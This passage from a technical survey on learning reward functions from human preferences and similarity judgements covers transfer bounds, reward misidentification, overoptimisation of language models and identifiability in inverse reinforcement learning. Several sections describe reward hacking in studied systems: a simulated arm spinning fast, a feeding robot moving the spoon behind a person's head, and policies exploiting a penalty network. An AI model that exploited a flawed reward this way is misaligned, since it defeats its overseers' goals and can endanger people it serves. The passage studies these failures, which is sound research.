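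*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* extends the idea of diversity to other losses and non-linear features. Training tasks count as diverse if any representation that is nearly as good as the true one on average over those tasks is also nearly as good on the worst new task. For linear tasks with squared error, this definition reduces to the condition on ν.

The same paper gives a bound for logistic regression, which is how most systems in the preceding sections fit a linear head to comparisons. If t training tasks have n examples each and the new task has m, the excess loss is at most of order

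(1/ν)·(√(dr²/(nt)) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m)

The square roots mean that halving the bound takes four times as much data. The theorem also requires n to be at least of order d, so for the robot arm each training user would have to answer thousands of questions.

*Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (Even and Massoulié, 2025) weakens that requirement for a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss. The total number of answers must be well above rd, but each user, whether in training or new, needs only well above r answers. In the earlier experiments with constructed text users, 30 answers were enough to fit a useful head with 32 weights, so a head can be useful with fewer answers than this kind of theorem requires.

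If each training user gives only one answer, the natural estimator in Even and Massoulié's analysis needs a number of users that grows exponentially with r, even when the answers contain no noise. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan's estimator for linear regression works with a few answers per task if there are enough tasks (roughly dr), but it relies on the inputs being normally distributed. How much having more users can make up for short questionnaires depends on such assumptions.

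### Where the assumptions fail

With few adaptation examples, the error of fitting the head can be larger than anything FPE measures. Suppose an owner gives each path a numerical score, and ordinary least squares fits the head to these scores. For the two embeddings above, the expected error averaged over evenly spread rewards is as follows:

| Scores from the new owner | Embedding A | Embedding B |
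|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With five scores, B predicts no better than a constant. A does better because its head has one weight to fit instead of two. A penalty on large weights would reduce both errors, but FPE would still describe only the bottom row.

Rewards may also be non-linear. Suppose an owner wants the mug at a medium height, so the reward falls with the square of the distance from the average height. A representation can contain height exactly, with an FPE of zero, and a linear head on it will still score 50%. A linear head can't represent this reward because it rises with height below the average and falls with height above it.

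A flexible head solves this problem, and accurate feature recovery still limits the error in predicting the reward. If a reward never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the features, a head that can compute the same function from the probe's predictions has a mean squared error of at most L²·k·FPE. However, accurate reward prediction no longer implies a low FPE, because a large head can use feature information that a linear probe cannot recover.

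*Sample Efficient Subspace-Based Representations for Nonlinear Meta-Learning* (Gulluk, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves a related bound for learning the features themselves from non-linear tasks. For a family of models that includes logistic regression, the extra loss on a new task is at most of order √(r/n) plus a term proportional to the error in the learned subspace. The estimator multiplies each label by its input and averages the results. This works for many non-linear tasks, but not for the owner who wants a medium height. The paths above and below the average cancel out, so this owner's data does not help the estimator learn that height matters.

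The inputs may also change in a new task, but Σ describes the probe's errors on one set of behaviours, and all the bounds above assume that the new task has the same kind of inputs as the training tasks. In the earlier example, a cup usually stands next to the laptop, so the distances from the two objects have a correlation of 0.9. If a representation contains only the distance from the cup, the probe's error for the laptop distance is 0.19 in the original scenes. If somebody then moves the cup so that the distances become unrelated, the same probe's error rises to 1.81, which is far worse than predicting a constant. A robot that searches for paths with a high learned reward can cause a similar shift by itself.

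Finally, people may not share all their features. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, allow each task's weights to lie partly outside the shared subspace. Many small individual differences can then outweigh a few large shared features. If the variance is 1 in each of the r shared directions and v in each of the other d − r, the shared directions account for r/(r + v(d − r)) of the total variance, which is only 16% when r = 4, d = 2,037 and v = 0.01.

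Datta and colleagues use "task diversity" for v, the variation outside the shared features. This variation makes the shared features harder to find and limits how useful they are once found. The term usually means nearly the opposite, that the training tasks are spread over the shared features, which helps a system learn them.

### How SIRL learns from similarity judgements

*SIRL* reported both FPE and TPA for the same representations in 2023, so its results can be used to test how well the two measures agree. A person picks the two most similar of three paths, and the system trains φ to place those two close together and the third further away.

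The distance between two paths is the squared distance between their embeddings, d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖². For a path P, a similar path Q and a dissimilar path N, the triplet loss is

max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + margin, 0)

The loss is zero once P is closer to Q than to N by at least the margin. Since the person doesn't say whether P or Q is the reference, the system adds the same expression with P and Q swapped. Suppose the margin is 1, d(P, Q) is 0.5, d(P, N) is 0.8 and d(Q, N) is 2. The first expression is 0.5 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.7, and the second is zero because 0.5 − 2 + 1 is negative. Training therefore moves P closer to Q or away from N.

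Bobu and colleagues reason that two behaviours seem similar when the features that matter are similar, even if the movements differ. In a simplified grid world where the only features were distance from a laptop and the angle of a cup, the trained network grouped paths that stayed far from the laptop and held the cup on its side, although they took different routes. It separated paths that followed almost the same route but differed in these features.

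Similarity judgements also avoid the diversity problem. One person's preferences reveal only one weighted sum of the features, and a feature with a weight of zero doesn't affect those preferences. A similarity judgement can depend on every feature the person notices, whatever they want the robot to do.

### What the simulations compared

The grid world is five by five cells and each path has nine positions, so the raw record of a path is 19 numbers (the coordinates and a final angle). The robot-arm world is much harder, with 2,037 numbers per path. Each world has the four true features listed earlier. The simulated person answers a similarity question by calculating these features for each path and choosing the two paths whose features are closest.

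All the representations had six outputs and came from networks of the same size. Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with these alternatives:

- a variational autoencoder (VAE), which needs no human answers
- preference training on a single simulated person who weights all four features equally
- preference training on 10 or 50 simulated people with different weights, using a shared network
- a random network

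The researchers also tried starting SIRL from the VAE's network. SIRL and the preference methods each received between 100 and 1,000 answers to train φ. They measured FPE with a linear probe and TPA on 20 random test rewards.

Giving each method the same number of answers slightly favours SIRL, because each of its answers can convey more information. Choosing two of three paths has three possible outcomes and can convey up to 1.58 bits, while a preference between two paths can convey at most 1 bit. This difference is too small to explain a large advantage.

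### Where feature error and accuracy agreed

In the grid world, both versions of SIRL had a lower FPE than every alternative. Among the preference methods, training on 10 people gave the lowest FPE, while training on 50 gave a higher FPE than the random network. In the arm world, both versions of SIRL had the lowest FPE once they had enough data, and the version that started from scratch did better than the one that started from the VAE.

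With 1,000 training answers, the TPA results followed the same pattern. Both versions of SIRL were more accurate than all the alternatives in both worlds, and the version without the VAE again did better in the arm world. The VAE alone did about as well as the other baselines in the grid world but much worse in the arm world. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the arm's larger and highly correlated input, which makes reconstruction a poor guide to what matters.

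The amount of training data mattered much more for the arm than for the grid. In the grid, each method's TPA was similar with 100, 500 or 1,000 answers. For the arm, 100 answers were too few for any method. SIRL without the VAE predicted preferences no better than chance, since its representation was frozen and gave the head little useful information. The preference methods did about as well as a random network that kept learning during the test. SIRL overtook the baselines only with more data.

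Much of the agreement between FPE and TPA follows from the experiment's design, because the test rewards were random weightings of the same four features that FPE measures. If the weights were equally likely to point in any direction, M is close to I/4, and the average reward error with a linear head and plenty of data is close to FPE by definition. The experiment used neural-network heads and limited data, so the agreement was not guaranteed, but it is not evidence that FPE would predict accuracy for rewards that depend on a fifth feature.

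The two measures also describe different conditions, since FPE always used frozen networks while the baselines kept learning during the main TPA test. A better-controlled test would freeze every representation, fit linear heads, and plot each reward's error against the wᵀΣw that the probe predicts. Departures from a straight line would show how much of the error comes from limited data or from changes in the inputs.

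### Why a random network often beat preference training

Bobu and colleagues were surprised that a random network was often a better starting point than one trained on preferences. Both networks continued to learn during the TPA test, so the preference training was often worse than none, which is a case of negative transfer. Their explanation is that preference training may pick up spurious features, and that correcting a wrong bias takes more data than starting without one.

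Task diversity theory suggests a further reason. A single person who weights all the features equally reveals only their sum, so ν is zero and three of the four directions in feature space have no effect on the labels. With 50 people, the weights cover every direction, but 100 answers in total is only two per person, fewer than the four features, and even 1,000 is only 20 per person. Ten people with up to 100 answers each fall between these cases, which is consistent with their better FPE in the grid. Increasing the number of people while holding the answers per person fixed would show whether too few answers per person was the main problem.

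A simulation like this can show that a method works under stated conditions. If people judge similarity by these four features and answer consistently, up to 1,000 judgements are enough to learn a better representation than the alternatives did with the same number of preferences. Knowing the features also makes it possible to attribute the better predictions to better recovery of those features. The simulation can't show that people judge similarity this way, and the simulated person is an ideal teacher for SIRL because it applies exactly the features that FPE later checks. Bobu and colleagues found a much smaller effect with real participants.

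The 2023 baselines were also small networks trained from scratch on limited data, so their ranking is weak evidence about representations from today's large pre-trained models. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) partly supports the finding about random networks. It trained features from people's choices of which sounds, videos and head movements to try out on a small robot, then tested them on rankings from 42 other people. With neural-network heads, a random embedding tied for the highest TPA on head movements, but not on videos or sounds.

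The same paper also fitted linear heads and measured how closely the learned weights matched each person's preferred direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 128 outputs, the random embedding averaged 0.272 for head movements, higher than the paper's basic method (0.217), but only 0.004 for videos and 0.000 for sounds. Head movements are short sequences of joint angles, so a random network probably preserves most of what matters in them. A random baseline is much harder to beat for some kinds of input than for others.

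## When accurate preference predictions lead to bad behaviour

A robot with a learned reward searches for the behaviour that scores highest, which can be unlike anything in the comparisons used to test the reward. A reward that predicts nearly every held-out choice can therefore still make the robot act badly.

The usual measure of the damage is regret: the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour the system chooses. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, on the same scale. The best behaviour is x*, and x̂ is the behaviour with the highest learned reward. If r̂ is within ε of r for both of them, then

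r(x*) − r(x̂) ≤ 2ε

The errors can raise the score of x̂ by at most ε and lower the score of x* by at most ε, so if the true gap were larger than 2ε, x* would still come first. High test preference accuracy (TPA) doesn't guarantee a small ε, because TPA is an average over sampled pairs, whereas a search for a high learned reward favours behaviours whose reward the model overestimates.

A small error in the learned reward can cause bad behaviour. Suppose the learned reward is r̂ = r + 0.05s, where r is the true reward and s is how fast the robot's arm spins, which the owner doesn't care about. If r and s are independent and normally distributed over the test paths, each with a standard deviation of 1, r̂ ranks 98.4% of pairs correctly. But if the arm can spin 100 standard deviations faster than average, doing so adds 5 points of learned reward. If even an excellent path is only 3 points better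 than average, the robot will spin its arm rather than follow that path.

### Checking a reward by optimising it

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call this failure reward misidentification. The learned reward has a low test error, but a system that optimises it does poorly under the true reward. Their check has four steps:

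1. Measure accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data. A low score would point to an ordinary problem, such as too little data.
2. Optimise the learned reward with reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Train a second policy on the true reward.
3. Score both policies by the true reward.
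4. Score both policies by the learned reward. If its own policy gets the higher score, the learned reward is at fault. If the other policy does, reinforcement learning failed to find behaviour that the learned reward ranks highly.

Step 4 made a difference for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, against 86% for the one trained on the true reward. The better policy also received a higher learned reward (816 against 191), so the learned reward did not cause the other policy's lower success rate.

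Tien and colleagues found real misidentification in three other simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. For the training data, they recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program compared every pair of attempts by their true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The test set had 1,770 comparisons between 60 new attempts.

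| Task | Test accuracy | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Learned reward of these two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The test set included attempts where the arm folded, and the learned reward correctly ranked them below successful ones. But the good attempts in the training data were slightly faster, so the learned reward rose a little with speed. The optimised arm reached speeds far beyond anything in the data.

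In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and then continued behind the head. Suppose the spoon's position is −10 when it is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and 10 when it is 10 centimetres behind. The true reward depends on distance from the mouth, so it might be −10, 0 and −10 at these points. The learned reward followed the signed position, which gives −10, 0 and 10. Both rewards rank positions in front of the face identically, and nearly all the recorded attempts stayed there. A linear probe on the same attempts would have missed the problem too, because signed position predicts distance almost perfectly while the spoon is in front.

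More comparisons improved behaviour in only some tasks. As their number increased from 780 to 52,326, success in feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but success in itch scratching never got much above 1%. In Reacher, test accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, while the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The 52,326 comparisons were also less varied than one might expect, because they all came from the same 324 attempts.

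### Spurious features, noise and missing information

Reacher's input includes the arm's joint angles and speeds, which have no direct effect on the true reward. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed such spurious inputs, and it was worse the more of them they left in. Removing spurious inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the model had learned the wrong function of an input that does determine the true reward, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

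In the itch-scratching task, the robot still failed after the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, used perfect labels, collected more data and enlarged the network. A scratch requires contact near the itch, movement since the last contact and limited force. The input already contained enough information to detect a scratch, but performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made one. This is evidence for learning such high-level features separately, before fitting a reward.

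Missing features did the most damage. In another feeding experiment, the researchers hid all information about the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot didn't need to see the food to do the task. With a learned reward, success was 97% if the reward model had the food information and 4% if it didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Similarly, if a frozen representation omits a feature, every head that uses the representation lacks that information.

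When simulated users sometimes chose the worse attempt, the policies were far worse than with perfect users, even though test accuracy was as high or higher. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that were trained on less data.

As a possible remedy, Tien and colleagues penalised the robot for leaving the region that the training data covers, using a second network to estimate how unusual each action was. Performance got even worse, because the robot exploited that network as well.

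Later research has focused on collecting comparisons that separate a true feature from a spurious one. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study this. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. If the agent always walks straight to its goal and stops, calm water predicts that it has arrived, although stopping anywhere would also calm the water. Their method selects the recording whose place in the ranking would be most informative for the reward model, then asks for comparisons to find that place. In a world with lava, it averaged a return of 17.7 over five runs, against 8.7 for ordinary preference learning, whose results varied widely because it learned the spurious goal in some runs. The overall evidence is modest, since the method brought little or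 no improvement in two of the six worlds.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses a similar test for robot arms. Each scene has two cubes, and the size that determines the reward is correlated with an irrelevant colour. For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats the length and style of a response as spurious features and requires the reward to stay the same when only they change. A developer can test this by lengthening responses without adding content.

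### Similar weights, different paths

A robot may choose a poor path even with the right features and almost the right weights. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews how researchers evaluate learned rewards when they know the user's true weights w.

Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights w′ with w. The most common is alignment, the cosine of the angle between them:

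w′·w / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖)

Reward-based measures instead use w′ to plan a path and then score that path with w. They include regret and relative reward, which is the path's score divided by the highest possible score. A third group, predictive measures, includes TPA.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora use a path-planning example to show that the first two groups can conflict. The vehicle moves at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are w = (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4). Both have an alignment of 0.98 with w.

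| Estimate | Alignment | Regret, first destination | Regret, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

A is better for the first destination and B for the second. Alignment can't distinguish them, and regret measured on one trip gives the wrong ranking for the other. This happens because the best path does not change smoothly with the weights. The best path around an obstacle may stay on the same side over a wide range of weights and then switch sides after a tiny change.

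Two theorems describe the worst case. Regret can be arbitrarily large for any alignment below 1, and a high relative reward in one planning problem does not rule out a relative reward of 0 in another.

The first theorem depends on features that can take unlimited values. For example, suppose path P scores 3t more than path Q on the first feature and 2.1t less on the second. With estimate A, P's advantage is 0.4 × 3t − 0.6 × 2.1t = −0.06t, so the robot takes Q. With the user's own weights, P's advantage is 0.45t, and this loss grows without limit as t does. If the features are bounded, so is the regret:

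regret ≤ ‖w − w′‖ · ‖φ(x*) − φ(x̂)‖

This follows because x̂ scores at least as high as x* under w′. On a real robot, height and distance have a limited range, so nearly perfect weights guarantee a small regret. The bound guarantees little when the weights are only roughly right.

To test how the measures relate in less extreme cases, Wilde and Alonso-Mora used three planning problems: the vehicle, a driving simulator and a robot arm that serves drinks. They drew sets of 100 random weight vectors and treated each vector as a possible estimate of a user's weights. Across 1,000 combinations of user and planning problem, the average correlation between alignment and relative reward was 0.41 for the vehicle and 0.45 for each of the other two. Individual correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. For one user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 led to less than a quarter of the possible relative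 reward.

The correlation between relative reward in one planning problem and in another was also weak for the vehicle (0.44) and the driving simulator (0.48), but it was 0.80 for the drinks robot. Averaging regret over many planning problems avoids relying on any single one. The estimates were random rather than learned, so many were far from the user's weights. The results therefore show that alignment is a poor guide over the whole range of estimates, but they don't show separately how it performs among the good estimates that a working algorithm would produce.

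### Accuracy and training in language models

Developers use reward models with language models in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model so that high-reward responses become more likely.

When a language model is trained long enough to maximise a learned reward, that reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Leo Gao and colleagues introduced a set-up for studying it that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also uses. A large "gold" reward model, used in place of people, labels the comparisons that train a smaller reward model and later provides the true score of the optimised language model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language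 Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two reward models' scores as the measure of overoptimisation. Larger reward models and more training data reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it.

Outside such experiments, developers have no gold model to consult. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that they instead judge a reward model by training a language model on it and asking people to rate the responses. The result depends on the training algorithm, the amount of computation and other choices. The training data and the final ratings also both come from people's approval, so if people tend to approve of confident wrong answers, the final ratings will favour those answers too.

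Accuracy on held-out comparisons is much easier to measure than the performance of a language model trained with the reward model, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models that performed quite differently.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified one reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while the speed of training also depends on their variance over the responses that the language model is likely to write. Suppose a reward model gives 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 to three likely responses and −1 to a terrible one that the language model never writes. Its ranking may be perfect, but training gets almost no signal about which of the three likely responses to favour. Razin and colleagues proved a lower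 bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises it tenfold.

In their experiments, another reward model served as the true reward. They trained several reward models for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using different mixtures of its own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by moving the true reward's values closer together without changing their order.

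| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the language model much more slowly than the less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward even raised the true score faster than training on the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with the improvement in true score was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the public dataset. The negative correlations are partly due to including the artificial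 squeezed reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

Low variance slows learning, which is a different problem from the spinning arm, where the robot efficiently learned the wrong behaviour. With longer training, the true score under a learned reward levelled off sooner and could decline. Low variance may also help explain why the bunched predictions of Yang and colleagues' fitted reward limited their simulated robot's performance.

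### When reward errors help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes in a reward speed up training. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes up the score that determines a response's probability at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the current probability of response y, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward of the language model's responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average is −0.62. The push is 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 for the best response and 0.2 × 1.42 ≈ 0.284 for the mediocre one, about 18 times as large. Training can therefore settle on the mediocre response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, probability moves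 straight to the best one.

Other errors have almost no effect, such as errors on responses that the language model almost never writes, or rewards that are wrong but still below average. An error is harmful if it gives a bad response a high reward, or if it gives a bad response a middling reward and that response is common enough for training to get stuck on it.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis of how training works to revise the accuracy measure. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses still score below the language model's average reward. In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did. But it was still a weak guide to which reward model to use, because its correlations with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

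### Predicting performance for individual users

The gap between accuracy and performance also affects personalised rewards. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user with known personal criteria for a good answer. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters scored the answers out of 5 for meeting the criteria, giving about 4.9 to those written to meet them and about 1.5 to the others. Scores for factual accuracy differed much less.

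Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.9%. When it received the user's criteria, its accuracy was 98% to 99%. In the main test, the reward models were given no information about the user, so the 75.9% mostly reflects how often personal criteria match general ideas of a good answer. Giving general reward models the user's history directly made them less accurate, because their training had not prepared them to use it.

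Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models to improve a small language model, by best-of-16 sampling and by reinforcement learning. A larger language model scored the resulting answers against each user's criteria. Without any reward model, the average score was 0.136.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
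| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate model came first in both uses, but the least accurate came second. Two of the models made the language model considerably worse than before reinforcement learning. The researchers had removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which leaves more room for overoptimisation.

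The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper calls its benchmark a faithful predictor of performance, but six models are too few to support that, because a rank correlation over six items has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B alone would raise the benchmark's correlations to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for reinforcement learning.

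### When accuracy does predict performance

Accuracy can predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which had one correct response among four. They then used 113 of these models to choose among 16 responses to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between accuracy and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

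There are two reasons for the close relationship. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the n responses, however spread out its rewards are. Best-of-n also limits how far the system can stray from ordinary behaviour, because it can make any response at most n times as likely as before. If one in a million of a language model's responses gets a high reward it doesn't deserve, best-of-16 returns such a response at most 16 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so it can turn a rare response into the usual one.

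In reinforcement learning, a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained model's performance mainly at the lower end of the accuracy scale. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 reward models. Its average on nine benchmarks rose from 54.1 to about 60 with any matching reward model whose accuracy score was between 49.8 and 68.5. Accuracy scores separated the poor reward models from the decent ones but did not show which of the decent ones was best. A study that includes some very poor reward models will therefore find a higher correlation than one that compares only good ones.

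Even this rough relationship held only when the reward model and the language model had the same origin. When the reward model came from a different version of the same family, performance dropped significantly, and high-scoring reward models often did not help at all. Performance also fell when the two models had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a successful reward model instead of reusing the model itself.

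The comparisons also have to resemble what the system will produce. Of the learned rewards in Razin and colleagues' experiment, the one trained on the public dataset was the most accurate on that dataset (76.2%) but the least accurate on the language model's own responses (58.7%). They found that rewards with this pattern trained the language model poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. A test on the model's own responses would have revealed the weakness before training. The test needs to be repeated during training because the responses change.

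Accuracy is a better guide when optimisation stops early or includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Razin and colleagues found that language models trained with more accurate rewards typically changed less in reaching a given true score.

The same conditions apply to a robot whose reward uses a learned representation. An experimenter can fit a head, let the robot plan with it, and ask for new comparisons between the planned paths and ordinary ones. If the spoon goes behind the person's head, one of these comparisons reveals an error that 1,770 test comparisons missed. Simple rewards are also safer. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward no longer significantly favoured bad policies.

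## Testing a learned reward in a changed environment

A robot that behaves well with its learned reward may behave badly after somebody moves the furniture or replaces a motor, because many rewards can produce the same behaviour in one environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. An owner prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is reachable, the robot goes there and nobody notices the mistake. If A becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the outcome the owner likes least.

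A learned reward can fail in a changed environment even if its training data includes the true reward values. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a small grid where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The learned reward closely matched these values on an expert's recorded moves, but it relied on a spurious feature. In a modified grid with the same rule, the learned reward was about 0, instead of 1, when the agent reached the goal.

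### Potential shaping

Changes in an environment are easier to describe when the reward is given for each step instead of for a whole path. At each step, the robot is in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of each s′ given s and a. The robot maximises the discounted total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

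Potential shaping changes the reward of each step to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Over an endless run, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀). Since that term depends only on the starting state, the best behaviour stays the same.

For example, suppose a mug is either beside a laptop or away from it, and the true reward is 1 for every step that begins with the mug away. Command A leaves the mug where it is, and command B moves it to the other position. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 when the mug is away and 0 when it is beside the laptop.

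| Mug at the start of the step | Command | Mug at the end | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside | A | Beside | 0 | 0 |
| Beside | B | Away | 0 | 9 |
| Away | A | Away | 1 | 0 |
| Away | B | Beside | 1 | −9 |

If the mug starts beside the laptop, the best plan under either reward is to send B once and then A forever, for a total of 9.

Suppose a new controller swaps the effects of the two commands, but the reward still gives each command the value in the table. The robot should send A once and then B, but it sends B forever, collecting 9 per step while the mug stays beside the laptop. With this controller, the shaped reward ranks all plans from the same starting position in reverse order.

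The best plan is wrong on the new controller because the reward gives the bonus for the command instead of the result. If the formula used the position the mug actually reached, B would earn nothing on the new controller, and the best plan would again be correct. Gleave and colleagues note that shaping in this form is harmless under any dynamics. But on the old controller each command always had the same result, so a network trained on recordings from that controller could learn either form.

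### What behaviour can identify

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people can have several reasons for the same action, so behaviour only partly determines the reward. The method also needs a model of how people turn preferences into actions, and any simple model will be partly wrong.

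Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what remains unknown when the model is right. Their experts maximise the reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy), so better actions are more likely but every action has some chance. If π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, then every reward of the form

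r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

explains the behaviour perfectly. Here λ is the size of the randomness bonus, T gives the transition probabilities, and v is any function of the state. With 100 states, 100 numbers remain free, even with unlimited demonstrations. The possible rewards differ from each other by potential shaping.

A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics can remove this freedom, because the true reward has to explain both experts. For each environment, stack the matrices I − γTₐ for all actions a into one tall matrix, and call the results M₁ and M₂. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

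rank [M₁ M₂] = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank is one short of full because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. For the mug, the combined matrix is four by four and has rank 3, so experts on both controllers would reveal the reward. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently.

No number of experts is enough to recover the reward completely if the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. A bonus for every rainy step doesn't change anyone's behaviour, so it can't be inferred from behaviour, but it is also harmless. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask whether every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in a particular new environment. They prove that this holds exactly when observing another expert in the new environment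 would add no information about the reward. In a grid world with random wind, they never recovered the reward completely, but after they observed four experts with different winds, the recovered reward worked for other wind distributions.

Restricting the possible rewards also helps. If the reward depends only on the state, one expert can suffice to identify it, under a condition on the dynamics. If the reward is linear in known features, a rank condition again determines whether it can be identified. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest, with 400 states. For two experts with unrestricted rewards, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, two experts were enough to recover all three weights exactly.

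A good representation can therefore rule out some harmful rewards in advance. If φ contains only the mug's position, no head can produce the shaped reward in the table, because that reward gives A and B different values in the same position. A head can produce it if φ also contains the command.

Preference comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, because people can compare short clips that start in different states. If the command is A, the shaped reward gives 0 to a step with the mug beside the laptop and 0 to a step with the mug away from it, so a person who prefers the second step contradicts that reward. This works only if people judge only what happens within the clip. If they also give credit for a promising final position, their answers may teach the system a shaping bonus.

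### When two experts are too similar

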